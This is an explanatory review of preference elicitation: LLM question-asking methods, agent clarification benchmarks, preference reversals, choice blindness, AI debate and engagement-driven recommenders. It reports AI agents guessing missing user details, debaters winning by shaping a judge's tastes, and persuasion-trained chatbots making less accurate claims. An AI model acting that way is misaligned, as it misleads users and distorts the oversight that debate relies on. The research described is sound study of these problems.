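A language model can also ask about things that aren't on a fixed list of attributes, such as the mosquitoes in Bali. Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested this approach with 388 real people in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) and called it generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 questioned each participant for five minutes about one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. It asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for them to judge. It then predicted their answers to new cases.

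Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than these paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded speed. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing. The paragraphs could also be wrong. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

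GPT-4 was only following a prompt, but later researchers trained models to ask better questions. In *TO-GATE*, Dou and Liu (2025) used one model to ask questions and another to play a user whose persona was hidden from the questioner. GPT-4, which could see the persona, wrote an ideal answer to each task. Out of ten conversations, they picked the one that made the ideal answer most probable and the one that made it least probable, then trained the questioner to prefer the first.

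With GPT-4 as the judge, answers from the model trained with TO-GATE beat those of the untrained model 83 per cent of the time. STaR-GATE, an earlier method that learned only from good conversations, won 74 per cent. But the order of the answers affected GPT-4's verdicts more than the choice of method did. TO-GATE won 90 per cent of comparisons in one order and 76 per cent in the other. Dou and Liu averaged the two, which removes the order bias from the comparison but doesn't show that GPT-4 judges as a real user would.

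In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a model to ask general questions before specific ones. They started with complete profiles of people's tastes in films and removed one detail at a time, beginning with the most specific. At each step, a language model wrote a question that would recover the missing detail. A smaller model trained on these examples learned to ask about genres before directors, and it reconstructed simulated users' profiles better than it had before training. But a more complete profile doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision, because someone's favourite director may be irrelevant to which film they should watch tonight.

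Much of this work relies on simulated users, which is a weakness. Li, Tamkin and colleagues found that GPT-4 could imitate people well on articles and email addresses but not on the moral question, where a simulated user would be most useful.

Wojtowicz and colleagues did use real people, 450 for moral dilemmas and 449 for films. They wanted to reduce the ambiguity of pairwise choices, where the options usually differ in many ways. If a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, people assume small classes had something to do with it and alphabetical order didn't, but a standard Bradley-Terry model treats the two explanations as equally plausible. The researchers had a language model identify ten attributes that matter in each domain, such as emotional depth in films, and restricted the preference model to those. The restricted model predicted participants' choices better than one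 using ten random combinations of features, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

Some participants could also correct the model. After each of 20 choices, they saw three plainly worded inferences about their tastes. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change its strength on a five-step scale. For dilemmas, keeping or removing inferences raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points, and changing their strength raised it by a further 2.3. For films, changing the strength added 2.6 points, but keeping or removing inferences made no reliable difference. The film participants who could keep or remove inferences still preferred the profile that included their corrections, so an asker's approval of a profile is weak evidence that it predicts what they will choose.

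### How often AI assistants ask

These methods all make a model ask questions, but AI assistants usually ask too few when the choice is left to them. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on planning trips for simulated travellers who only hinted at what they wanted.

A traveller who wanted direct flights, for example, might say that they kept a tight schedule. When models could recommend only one option for each part of the trip, the best model uncovered 26 per cent of the preferences through its own questions. Longer conversations didn't reliably help. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered the most preferences, but GPT-4o made better recommendations, so finding out what someone wants and acting on it seem to be partly separate skills. The 21 models in *PrefDisco* could ask up to five questions but asked about one and a half on average.

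Those models are now old, but newer ones have similar problems. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone, such as booking the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow. The agents saw a log of what the user had done before and could also question a simulated user. The log showed which restaurant was the usual one, but only the user could say how many people were coming.

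Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven agents, carried out 92 per cent of the required actions but got everything right in only 48 per cent of tasks. It asked for 44 per cent of the details that only the user could provide, while the other agents asked for between 11 and 26 per cent. Sometimes an agent noticed that a detail was missing and guessed, and sometimes it didn't notice, as when it booked a trip for whatever dates the app had already filled in. Many of these details were facts about the occasion rather than the user's tastes, which ought to make the gaps easier to spot.

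Telling the agents to ask before they started helped. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39 to 54 per cent, and the share of details it needed from the user that it asked for rose from 26 to 85 per cent. But the share of its questions that sought a new and necessary detail fell from 60 to 43 per cent.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests more recent models. Users left out the most requirements on tasks that involved finding information. On those tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23 per cent) and Claude Opus 5.5 (12 per cent) asked a question in more than 5 per cent of cases. The models asked 609 questions in total, of which 24 per cent were about a requirement the user had left out and 53 per cent were about something the user had already said.

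More reasoning doesn't seem to solve this, but training may. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores agents on software and database tasks with three to five missing pieces of information, and penalises both missed and unnecessary questions. Reinforcement learning on that score improved the agents' questions and their success at the tasks. The missing pieces were mostly facts, so it is unclear whether the skill would carry over to questions of taste.

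### When asking makes the answer worse

Asking a question can lower the expected value of a decision if the helper handles the reply badly. In theory, this can't happen when the question takes no time or effort, because the helper can always ignore the reply. Li, Bose and colleagues compared each model's answers with and without a chance to question the simulated user first. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and test (29 per cent), the answers suited the user less well when the model asked questions first.

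The answers also became less accurate, falling from 65.2 to 60.1 per cent correct. Most of that drop came from tailoring answers to the user's preferences rather than from the conversation, since models that received the user's full profile without having to ask still got only 61.8 per cent right. Accuracy fell sharply on competition mathematics but rose on one test of common sense.

*PersonaCUABench* compared runs of the same task with and without a question to the user. Four models did better in the runs where they asked, and five did worse. This was partly because 9 per cent of the simulated users' replies contradicted the task. Runs with such a reply scored 0.14 on average, against 0.29 for the others. Real askers might contradict themselves too, but these figures don't show how often.

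Answering questions can also make the asker check the result less carefully. *Is That Clear?* reports an experiment with 180 people, half of whom answered two questions about their preferences before an AI assistant made recommendations, while the other half got recommendations straight away. Those who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a requirement in their instructions.

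Participants were especially likely to miss an error close to something the assistant had asked about. In one scenario, they were buying a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. The assistant could ask whether the participant wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it, follow the answer, and still miss the deadline. Anyone could have checked the date, since it didn't depend on the participant's preferences. An asker who has just answered a question about taste may therefore be the wrong person to check the related facts, and a separate helper could do that instead.

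## When the asker has no settled preference

The methods for choosing questions treat each reply as evidence, possibly noisy, about weights that the traveller already has. Since the 1970s, psychologists have gathered evidence that people often have no such weights and form a preference only when somebody asks for it. Psychologists call such a preference *constructed*. What a traveller says they prefer may then depend on how the helper asks.

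### Preference reversals

The best-known evidence comes from a gambling experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), reported in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*. They offered 173 students pairs of bets with almost the same expected value. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for the right to play each one. If choices and prices both reflect how much someone values a bet, students should also have set the higher price on the bet they chose.

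Instead, 127 of the students (73 per cent) gave the long shot a higher price in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, so simple carelessness can't explain the pattern. Indifference can't either, because students rated their preference for the safe bet about equally strong whether or not they later reversed it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this explanation. The ratio between the two prizes predicted only which bet got the higher price, and the possible losses predicted only which bet people chose.

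In the third experiment, fourteen students played for real money and answered each question three times. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. They still priced the long shot higher in 56 per cent of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic include a transcript of an interview afterwards with one student, who chose the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with both his bids and his choices.

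Gamblers spending their own money behaved the same way. *Response-induced reversals of preference in gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports an experiment run by a professional dealer in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 players finished at least one game. They chose the safe bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81 per cent) they later put a higher price on the long shot. Players also reversed in 76 per cent of the relevant cases when the bets lost money on average. This counts against the idea that they may have asked high prices because they wanted to keep the exciting bets and play them, since that motive would have made reversals less likely with losing bets. The 76 per cent figure is weaker, however, because the analysis had to leave out 182 of the 530 pairs of losing bets.

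The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment in 1979 with controls they thought might remove the effect. The effect remained, and many other researchers have found it since. But the two bets in each pair were worth about the same on average, so the experiments show only that people's answers are unstable when the options are close. They don't show the same instability when one option is much better, as with a wonderful vacation and a miserable one.

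### Reasons for choices people didn't make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) gives reason to doubt that a helper can get past unstable answers by asking for the reasons behind them. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

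Participants objected at once to only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent). Including the swaps they said afterwards that they had noticed, they detected no more than 26 per cent. Most of those who didn't notice explained a choice they hadn't made, and some praised a feature that only the substituted face had. Someone who had picked a blonde, for example, might praise the other woman's dark hair. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap judged them as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Johansson and colleagues call the effect *choice blindness*.

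Later experiments have produced very different detection rates. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents noticed about 10 per cent of swaps at the time, while children noticed about half. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, experimenters altered participants' ratings, and the detection rate was 40.5 per cent.

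These rates measure only what people say. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two experiments that tested whether people notice swaps but keep quiet. In the first, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a computer, which sometimes showed them the other one as their choice. They objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, when the experimenters revealed the trick and showed them all the pairs, they picked out 84 per cent of the swapped ones. Only 7 per cent of swaps went unmentioned at both stages. Participants' pupils also widened after swaps they hadn't mentioned, as pupils do when people are surprised. Many of those who said nothing had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment.

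The second experiment used black-and-white faces, which are closer to Johansson and colleagues' photographs, and found weaker evidence that people notice swaps without saying so. The 23 participants objected to 60 per cent of swaps at the time but later identified only 29 per cent of those they had let pass. The researchers also accept that their results may not fully apply to card tricks, where objecting means accusing the experimenter. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out a fear of speaking up.

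The dispute matters less to a helper who asks for reasons than to a psychologist who studies self-knowledge. Of the ten people in the photograph experiment who never objected, eight said they had given reasons for a picture they knew they hadn't chosen. So people can give a fluent explanation that has nothing to do with how they chose, whether or not they notice the swap. If a traveller says they picked Bali for its temples, a helper who takes this literally may plan a week of temple tours for someone who wanted to lie on a beach.

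Giving reasons may also change the preference. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who just tasted the jams correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 on average, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words, then adjust their preference to fit them.

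Agreement with experts is an odd test of taste, since a student who loves a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. In 1993, Wilson, Schooler and colleagues used a better test, letting students take home a poster and asking a few weeks later how much they liked it. Students who had first been asked to give reasons were less satisfied with their posters. This suggests that giving reasons had led them away from what they would enjoy, but two experiments on jam and posters can't show how often this happens with larger decisions.

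### Do preferences settle with experience?

Plott, who had helped confirm preference reversals, argued in 1996 that people who show them still have stable preferences, but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. On this view, called the *discovered preference hypothesis*, people answer impulsively when a task is unfamiliar, and more consistently as they make similar choices and experience the results. Also in 1996, James Cox and Grether reported that reversals were common when people first priced bets in an auction, but that after five rounds their prices mostly agreed with their choices.

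Choice blindness also seems to weaken when people know the options or care about them. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites an experiment in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85 per cent of swaps. In another experiment it cites, adults noticed nearly every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. Even people who miss a swap often keep their original preference. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, 62 per cent of the responses from people who missed a swap stayed with the original preference, and 20 per cent implied a significant change.

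Someone can also know what they want without being able to explain it. A traveller who says "I just like the sea" has given a useful answer, and the jam experiment suggests that pressing them for a better one may do harm. So the evidence supports trusting a plain statement about something familiar more than a precise number about something new, but it doesn't support ignoring what people say they prefer.

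The decisions people most want help with tend to be unfamiliar. Someone who buys coffee every morning gets hundreds of chances a year to learn which kind they like. The same person might choose between Alaska and Bali once, and will never find out how the other trip would have gone. Even if Plott's hypothesis is right, it may be little help with large decisions that people make only once.

### How the breakdown becomes part of the answer

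Suppose one helper splits "Where should I go on vacation?" into "How much is a week in Alaska worth to you?" and "How much is a week in Bali worth to you?", then picks the place with the higher figure. Another helper asks which place the traveller would choose. If the traveller has settled preferences, both methods should give the same answer. In the gambling experiments, pricing and choosing often gave opposite answers. The person who decides how to split the question may therefore decide the outcome, even if they know nothing about the traveller and don't care which place is picked.

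Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested in their 1972 report, as a general reason, that an attribute may count for more when it is in the same units as the answer. They expected, for example, that someone making an offer for a used car would give too much weight to the asking price and too little to the mileage. A traveller who has to value each trip in dollars might similarly give too much weight to a discount.

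Asking again doesn't solve the problem. When the traveller picked the hot trip over the wild one, the probability that they were a sunbather rose to 0.95. A second identical reply would raise it to 0.997 under the formula, but only if each reply has its own random error. If the wording influenced the traveller's first choice, it will probably influence the second in the same way, and the second reply adds almost no evidence. The student whose prices favoured one option and whose choices favoured the other, all three times, shows that answers can be consistent and still depend on how the question is asked.

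The order of the questions matters for a similar reason. Helpers in factored cognition work separately, but the asker hears every taste question and remembers the earlier ones. Bali wins when warmth is weighted above about 0.42. Suppose a traveller would give warmth a weight of 0.45 if one helper's questions about beaches came first, and 0.38 if another helper's questions about wildlife did. The destination then depends on which helper asks first, even though the traveller answers sincerely and neither helper tries to influence them.

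A helper can ask the traveller both to choose between options and to put a price on them, or vary the order between conversations. If the replies conflict, the helper has learned that the weight is unsettled and can use a range instead of a single number, as minimax regret allows. But the helper still can't tell which wording revealed the traveller's real preference, or whether the traveller has one.

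### Defining preferences by quick reactions

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong accepts that most preferences aren't in a person's mind at any given moment. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, he defines a person's preferences as all the judgments they would make in response to *hypotheticals*. A hypothetical is a short event, such as a friend's question or an email, that makes someone imagine two situations and judge one better than the other.

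A judgment J(A, B) compares two sets of situations, A and B, in a person's mental model of the world. It is positive if the person thinks A is better, and its size shows how strongly they think so. Swapping A and B reverses the sign. The person makes only a few such judgments in a week, but we can ask what they would have judged if a particular hypothetical had come up.

Armstrong adds two restrictions to keep an AI system from changing the preferences it is supposed to learn. The hypotheticals have to be brief, and the system must treat each one as if it were the first the person had been asked in some period, perhaps a week. Nobody could ask someone thousands of first questions, so the system would have to estimate most of the replies. Some hypotheticals would raise issues the person has never considered, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living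 tribe. Armstrong wants to know how the person would react now, without imagining them as wiser or better informed.

Treating each question as if the traveller were asked it first would remove the effect of order, but wording would still matter. "Would you like to step off the plane into warm sunshine?" and "Could you sleep in that humidity?" might lead to opposite judgments about Bali. Armstrong expects such contradictions and leaves them for a later stage that combines the judgments. Combining them is hard because there are endless ways to word a question. If the system counted how many wordings favour Bali, the total would depend on which ones it included.

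Commenters on the proposal raised two other difficulties. A person may prefer an apple to an orange today and the reverse tomorrow. Unless the model also includes the day, this breaks the rule that swapping the options reverses the sign. Armstrong answers that such preferences depend on circumstances. Someone might also give a random answer to an unfamiliar question and then defend it to stay consistent. Armstrong replies that this doesn't matter when nobody has asked the question. Leaving the question unasked avoids changing the person, but it doesn't make a random first answer a better guide to what they want.

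### The case against treating preferences as basic

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that the problem goes beyond eliciting preferences, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values, such as wanting an adventure or owing their family some rest. Much alignment research assumes that people act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function, and that an AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a utility function leaves out the reasons and values behind those preferences.

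They also object to the usual way of allowing for inconsistency, the Bradley-Terry model and its relatives, because it treats departures from a person's true preferences as random noise. Departures are often systematic, as preference reversals are, so more data won't average them out. Some values may also be *incommensurable*, meaning that a person has no rate at which they would exchange one for the other. A traveller who can't say how much adventure would make up for missing a family reunion may have no such rate.

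One alternative they suggest is to let preferences be incomplete. A helper could record a range for each weight, or a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs of options but not others. It could then tell the traveller that Alaska beats a third destination on every count but that it can't yet rank Alaska against Bali. This is more honest than making up a number, but the traveller still has to choose where to go.

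Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also change the goal, so that a narrow system meets standards suited to its task and a general assistant acts as a good assistant would, even where the user's preferences conflict or change. They accept that learning a single score can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. Choosing a phone is probably such a task for most people.

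Zhi-Xuan and colleagues may be right that preferences come from reasons, but asking for those reasons may not be a reliable way for a helper to learn them. Choice blindness suggests that the reasons people state may be inventions, and the jam and poster experiments suggest that stating reasons may lead to a worse choice.

### Two AIs argue over Alaska and Bali

In debate, the asker judges an argument instead of answering a list of questions about their tastes. Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with two AI systems, Alice and Bob, that compete in an argument about where a person should go on vacation. The winner is the one the person decides gave the most true and useful information.

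Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side resigns because it believes nothing it could add would change the judge's mind. The debate doesn't end when the judge feels certain, because the judge felt sure of Bali before the passport came up.

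The debaters follow a single line of argument rather than listing everything relevant to the decision, such as Bali's nicer beaches or Alaska's mild summers. A debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice had answered "Bali" with "Wait, no, Hawaii", Bob should have won, because his proposal had already beaten her original one. Irving and colleagues expect a short exchange between strong debaters to stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments, just as one game of Go between two experts is evidence of who plays better.

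The argument depends on an assumption that Irving and colleagues state openly, that the judge can rank any two destinations. Call Alice's destination *x* and Bob's reply *y*, and let H(x, y) be 1 if the judge sides with Alice and 0 otherwise. Alice is sure to win if

∃x ∀y H(x, y) = 1

that is, if there is some *x* that beats every *y* Bob could offer. When the judge has a fixed ranking, only the best destination does this, so two moves are enough to find it.

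The formula gives a very different result when the judge has no fixed ranking. If the judge prefers whichever place they heard about last, no *x* beats every *y*, and Bob wins with any destination. If the judge sticks with whichever place they heard about first, every *x* works, and Alice wins with any destination. In both cases the result depends on the order of speaking, even if the debaters play perfectly.

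Debate also rests on a claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. That claim applies to the argument about the passport, since anyone can look up how long an expedited one takes. But "Bali is warm" and "Alaska is wild" are both true, so each debater can argue about taste without telling a lie that the other could expose.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on a question with a right answer. Two AI systems argued about which digit appeared in an image, and together they revealed six pixels to a judge that couldn't see the rest. The judge sided with the honest debater 88.9 per cent of the time, but identified the digit from six random pixels only 59.4 per cent of the time. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone could accept such results for telling a cat from a dog and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions.

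### Too many right answers

Armstrong objects that the vacation question has too many right answers, meaning answers the judge would endorse at the end of a debate. If Alice expects to lose the argument about the passport, her best move is to promote Alaska by talking about its untamed wilderness and new landscapes. Bob can do the same for Bali with its ancient civilisation and unfamiliar culture. Depending on the debate, the same judge might end up convinced that they have always been an explorer or that they have always loved history. The debaters gain by shaping the judge's tastes, though the judge may feel they have only discovered tastes they already had.

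The same thing can happen with a question that looks factual. Armstrong imagines a photograph of an animal that is genetically a cat but looks and behaves like a dog. Alice can argue that genes define a cat, and Bob can argue that a dog is whatever plays a dog's part in people's lives. They may then argue over a single pixel of the caption, but the verdict depends on whose definition the judge has already accepted.

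As a partial answer, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare with confidence. To defeat this argument, Bob would have to point to an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets or makes hard to compare. They warn that the judge mustn't accept arguments like Alice's too easily, or debaters would plead ignorance about everything. It would be obvious if debaters did this all the time, but much harder to notice if they failed to admit ignorance when they should have.

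Armstrong replies that most questions are somewhat ambiguous, so the debaters would instead compete to persuade the judge that this one is, or isn't, too ambiguous to answer. The objection seems right for questions of taste. Whether two places are too different for a given traveller to compare is itself partly a matter of taste, and a skilled debater could influence that judgment too.

One commenter suggested a different answer, "You could be convinced that either Alaska or Bali is a good vacation destination", and a way to check it. One group of helpers would work out the best case for Alaska and another the best case for Bali, and the judge would see whether each is convincing by itself. This avoids a problem with a single debate, where the first argument might win the judge over before they heard the second. Another commenter proposed having a third AI secretly predict which side would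 win if Alice spoke first and which if Bob did. After many debates, people could check how accurate its predictions were.

Both suggestions could reveal that a preference is unsettled, which is useful to know before buying a ticket. They are hard to carry out with one traveller, who can't forget the case for Alaska before hearing the case for Bali. Using a different judge for each case would solve that, but the judges might have different tastes. Irving and colleagues suggest countering biased judges with a majority vote among several people, which has the same problem. A vote can cancel out individual mistakes about facts, such as how long it takes to get a passport, but it would also substitute the group's taste for the traveller's on whether to prefer glaciers.

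### Can an AI adviser shift what people want?

Armstrong's objection assumes that an AI system can talk people into a preference. Large experiments on politics suggest it can, to some extent. In 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that argued for a candidate in a national election. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opposing voters were about 10 points.

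In the same year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 language models in experiments with nearly 77,000 people, covering 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to fill its messages with facts and evidence, increased its influence more than tailoring the messages to each person did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

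These conversations were one-sided, so an opponent might have exposed the false claims, though an opponent would do less to counter a true but selective description of a beach. It is also unclear how far the results apply to vacations. People often have firm political loyalties, which could make them harder to persuade than someone who has never thought about Alaska. But a traveller can recognise a sales pitch and may care more about their own trip than about a survey question.

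### What recent debate research asks of the judge

A 2025 plan from the UK government's AI Security Institute for using debate to train an AI system for research avoids the problem by excluding questions that involve value judgments. The system would work on conceptual and experimental questions in AI research. The plan also assumes that human judges, or a model that imitates them, reward correct answers reliably enough. Random mistakes should cancel out during training, so the main worry is systematic error, for example when an argument sways judges by appealing to their emotions.

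UK AISI expects moral and emotional bias to be less common in AI research than elsewhere, but calls getting good human input one of the hardest parts of the plan. Researchers could hold trial debates in mathematics and compare the verdicts with known answers, but there is no known answer for a traveller's taste. They could also let debaters block questions on which they think people are likely to be biased.

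The plan uses a version of debate in which one AI system breaks an argument into smaller claims and another estimates how probable each claim is. This method works only if small changes in those probabilities don't change the final answer. Otherwise the question gets no answer, which UK AISI considers safe, though not useful. A similar approach might suit a traveller whose weight on warmth is close to 0.42. A system that declined to choose between Alaska and Bali would at least avoid presenting a passing mood as a preference.

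Value judgments are hard to leave out, even in AI research. UK AISI's system would also help developers prioritise research directions, and a checker would judge whether a finished paper is informative. Both tasks involve mixed questions, whose answers depend on values as well as facts. Two developers could agree about every experimental result and still disagree about which direction to work on next month, because one cares more about safety and the other about speed.

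## Inferring tastes from behaviour in recommender systems

A *recommender system*, such as the ones that pick films on Netflix or videos on TikTok, chooses a few items for each person out of a huge number. It usually answers the taste question "What would this person like to watch?" without asking them, using a record of what they have watched, clicked or rated. It therefore relies on *revealed preferences*, which are preferences inferred from what someone chose or did. The record depends on which options the person saw and whether they chose what they wanted, but not on how a helper words a question.

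### Collaborative filtering

*Collaborative filtering* predicts how someone would rate an item from the ratings of many other people. In the mid-2000s *matrix factorisation* became the preferred way to do this, according to *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the field. It represents each user *u* by a short list of numbers, the vector p_u, and each item *i* by a vector q_i of the same length. The predicted rating is the *dot product* of the two vectors, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results:

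predicted rating = p_u · q_i

Suppose a travel site lets people rate places from −2 (hated it) to 2 (loved it). After thousands of ratings, it has these vectors for four places:

| Place | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Crete | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Bali | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Alaska | 0.1 | 1.2 |

For a traveller whose vector is (1.6, −0.8), the predicted rating is 1.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.88 for Bali and 1.6 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 1.2 = −0.80 for Alaska, so the site recommends Bali. The first number seems to represent warmth and the second wilderness, but the algorithm's designers choose only how many numbers to use and give it no information about either trait.

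The algorithm finds the vectors by making a *loss* as small as possible:

L = Σ (r_ui − p_u · q_i)² + λ (Σ |p_u|² + Σ |q_i|²)

The first sum measures how far the predictions are from the known ratings r_ui. The rest is a penalty on large numbers in the vectors, which keeps the algorithm from fitting a few ratings too closely, and λ sets its strength. The traveller in the example had rated Crete 2 and Norway −1. With the places' vectors fixed and no penalty, the best vector for this traveller would be (2, −1), which reproduces both ratings exactly. With λ at 0.25, it shrinks to (1.6, −0.8).

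The traveller has never rated Bali, so the prediction relies on other people's ratings. Bali's first number is high because travellers who loved Crete tended to like Bali too. If this traveller finds humid heat unbearable, the prediction will be wrong, and their two ratings could not have revealed this dislike, since Crete is dry and Norway is cold. The method works well for people with a common combination of tastes, but less well for others.

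A new user has no ratings, so the penalty is the only part of the loss that involves their vector. The best vector is therefore (0, 0), and every place gets a predicted rating of 0. *Combating the Cold Start User Problem in Model Based Collaborative Filtering* (2017) addresses this problem. Many versions of the method add a term for each item's popularity, so a new user sees whatever most people like. A single rating of 2 for Crete would change the vector to (1.6, 0), which gives some information about the user's taste for warmth but none about wilderness. A site can also ask new users a few well-chosen questions.

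### What clicks and watch time leave out

Most people rarely rate anything, so social media platforms instead predict engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

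Ranking by engagement holds people's attention. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, cite a finding that users whom Twitter kept on a chronological timeline saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day. When Meta tried partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram.

A click shows only that someone opened an item, not why, or whether they were glad afterwards. Someone who spends two minutes on a post may be fascinated or angry. Someone who finds what they need in five minutes and closes the app leaves less data than someone who searches for an hour without success. And a traveller who never sees a trip to Alaska can't show that they would like it.

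*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the nearly empty bowl whether the guest wants a refill or hopes the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

To work out when engagement is misleading, Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. The user sees one item after another. With probability *p*, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay.

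The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability *q*. Each item also takes time worth *W* that the user could have spent on something else. Once the reflective self has had enough, it gets nothing from further items, but the user can't leave until an item fails to tempt the impulsive self.

A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average and the second lasts p/(1 − p), so

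length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The benefit is what the reflective self gets. It can foresee its own weakness, and if the expected benefit is negative, the user doesn't open the app at all. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, raising it has these effects:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Benefit |
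|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that judged its changes by session length would see steady improvement until the user quit. It could also get nine-item sessions from content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer (q = 8/9) and has no moreishness. The benefit would then be 18 instead of 6, but the sessions would be equally long.

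Kleinberg and colleagues prove that there are only two ways the most engaging content available can fail to be the content that benefits the user most. The engaging content may be more moreish, or it may keep the reflective self interested for longer while giving that self less value per item, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short one. If the value per item falls from 3 to 1.5 and *q* rises from 0.8 to 0.9, a session doubles from 5 items to 10 and the benefit halves from 10 to 5, even with no impulsive self involved.

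When nothing on the platform is very moreish and every item has about the same value, maximising engagement nearly maximises benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this case to salad, which a host can safely refill. Removing everything tempting is not always best, because tempting content can also be more valuable. If value *v* rises from 3 towards 4 as moreishness *p* rises from 0 towards 1, the benefit rises from 10 to a peak of about 11.5 when *p* is 0.55, then falls to zero when *p* is about 0.94.

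A platform can find out which case it is in by surveying people after their sessions. If the benefit they report rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to check whether engagement is a good guide, rather than to rank individual items.

The model counts only what the reflective self values. If someone enjoys an hour of silly videos but wouldn't defend it afterwards, the enjoyment doesn't count. Kleinberg and colleagues adopt this view openly, but behaviour alone doesn't settle which self to believe, so they have to choose.

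### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested how well engagement ranking matches what people say they want. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the United States installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it on Twitter. They also answered questions about its tone, its politics and how it made them feel.

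The differences in the table between the algorithm's choices and the most recent tweets are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers vary. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Measure | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| User wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| User wants such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Author is angry (all tweets) | +0.47 |
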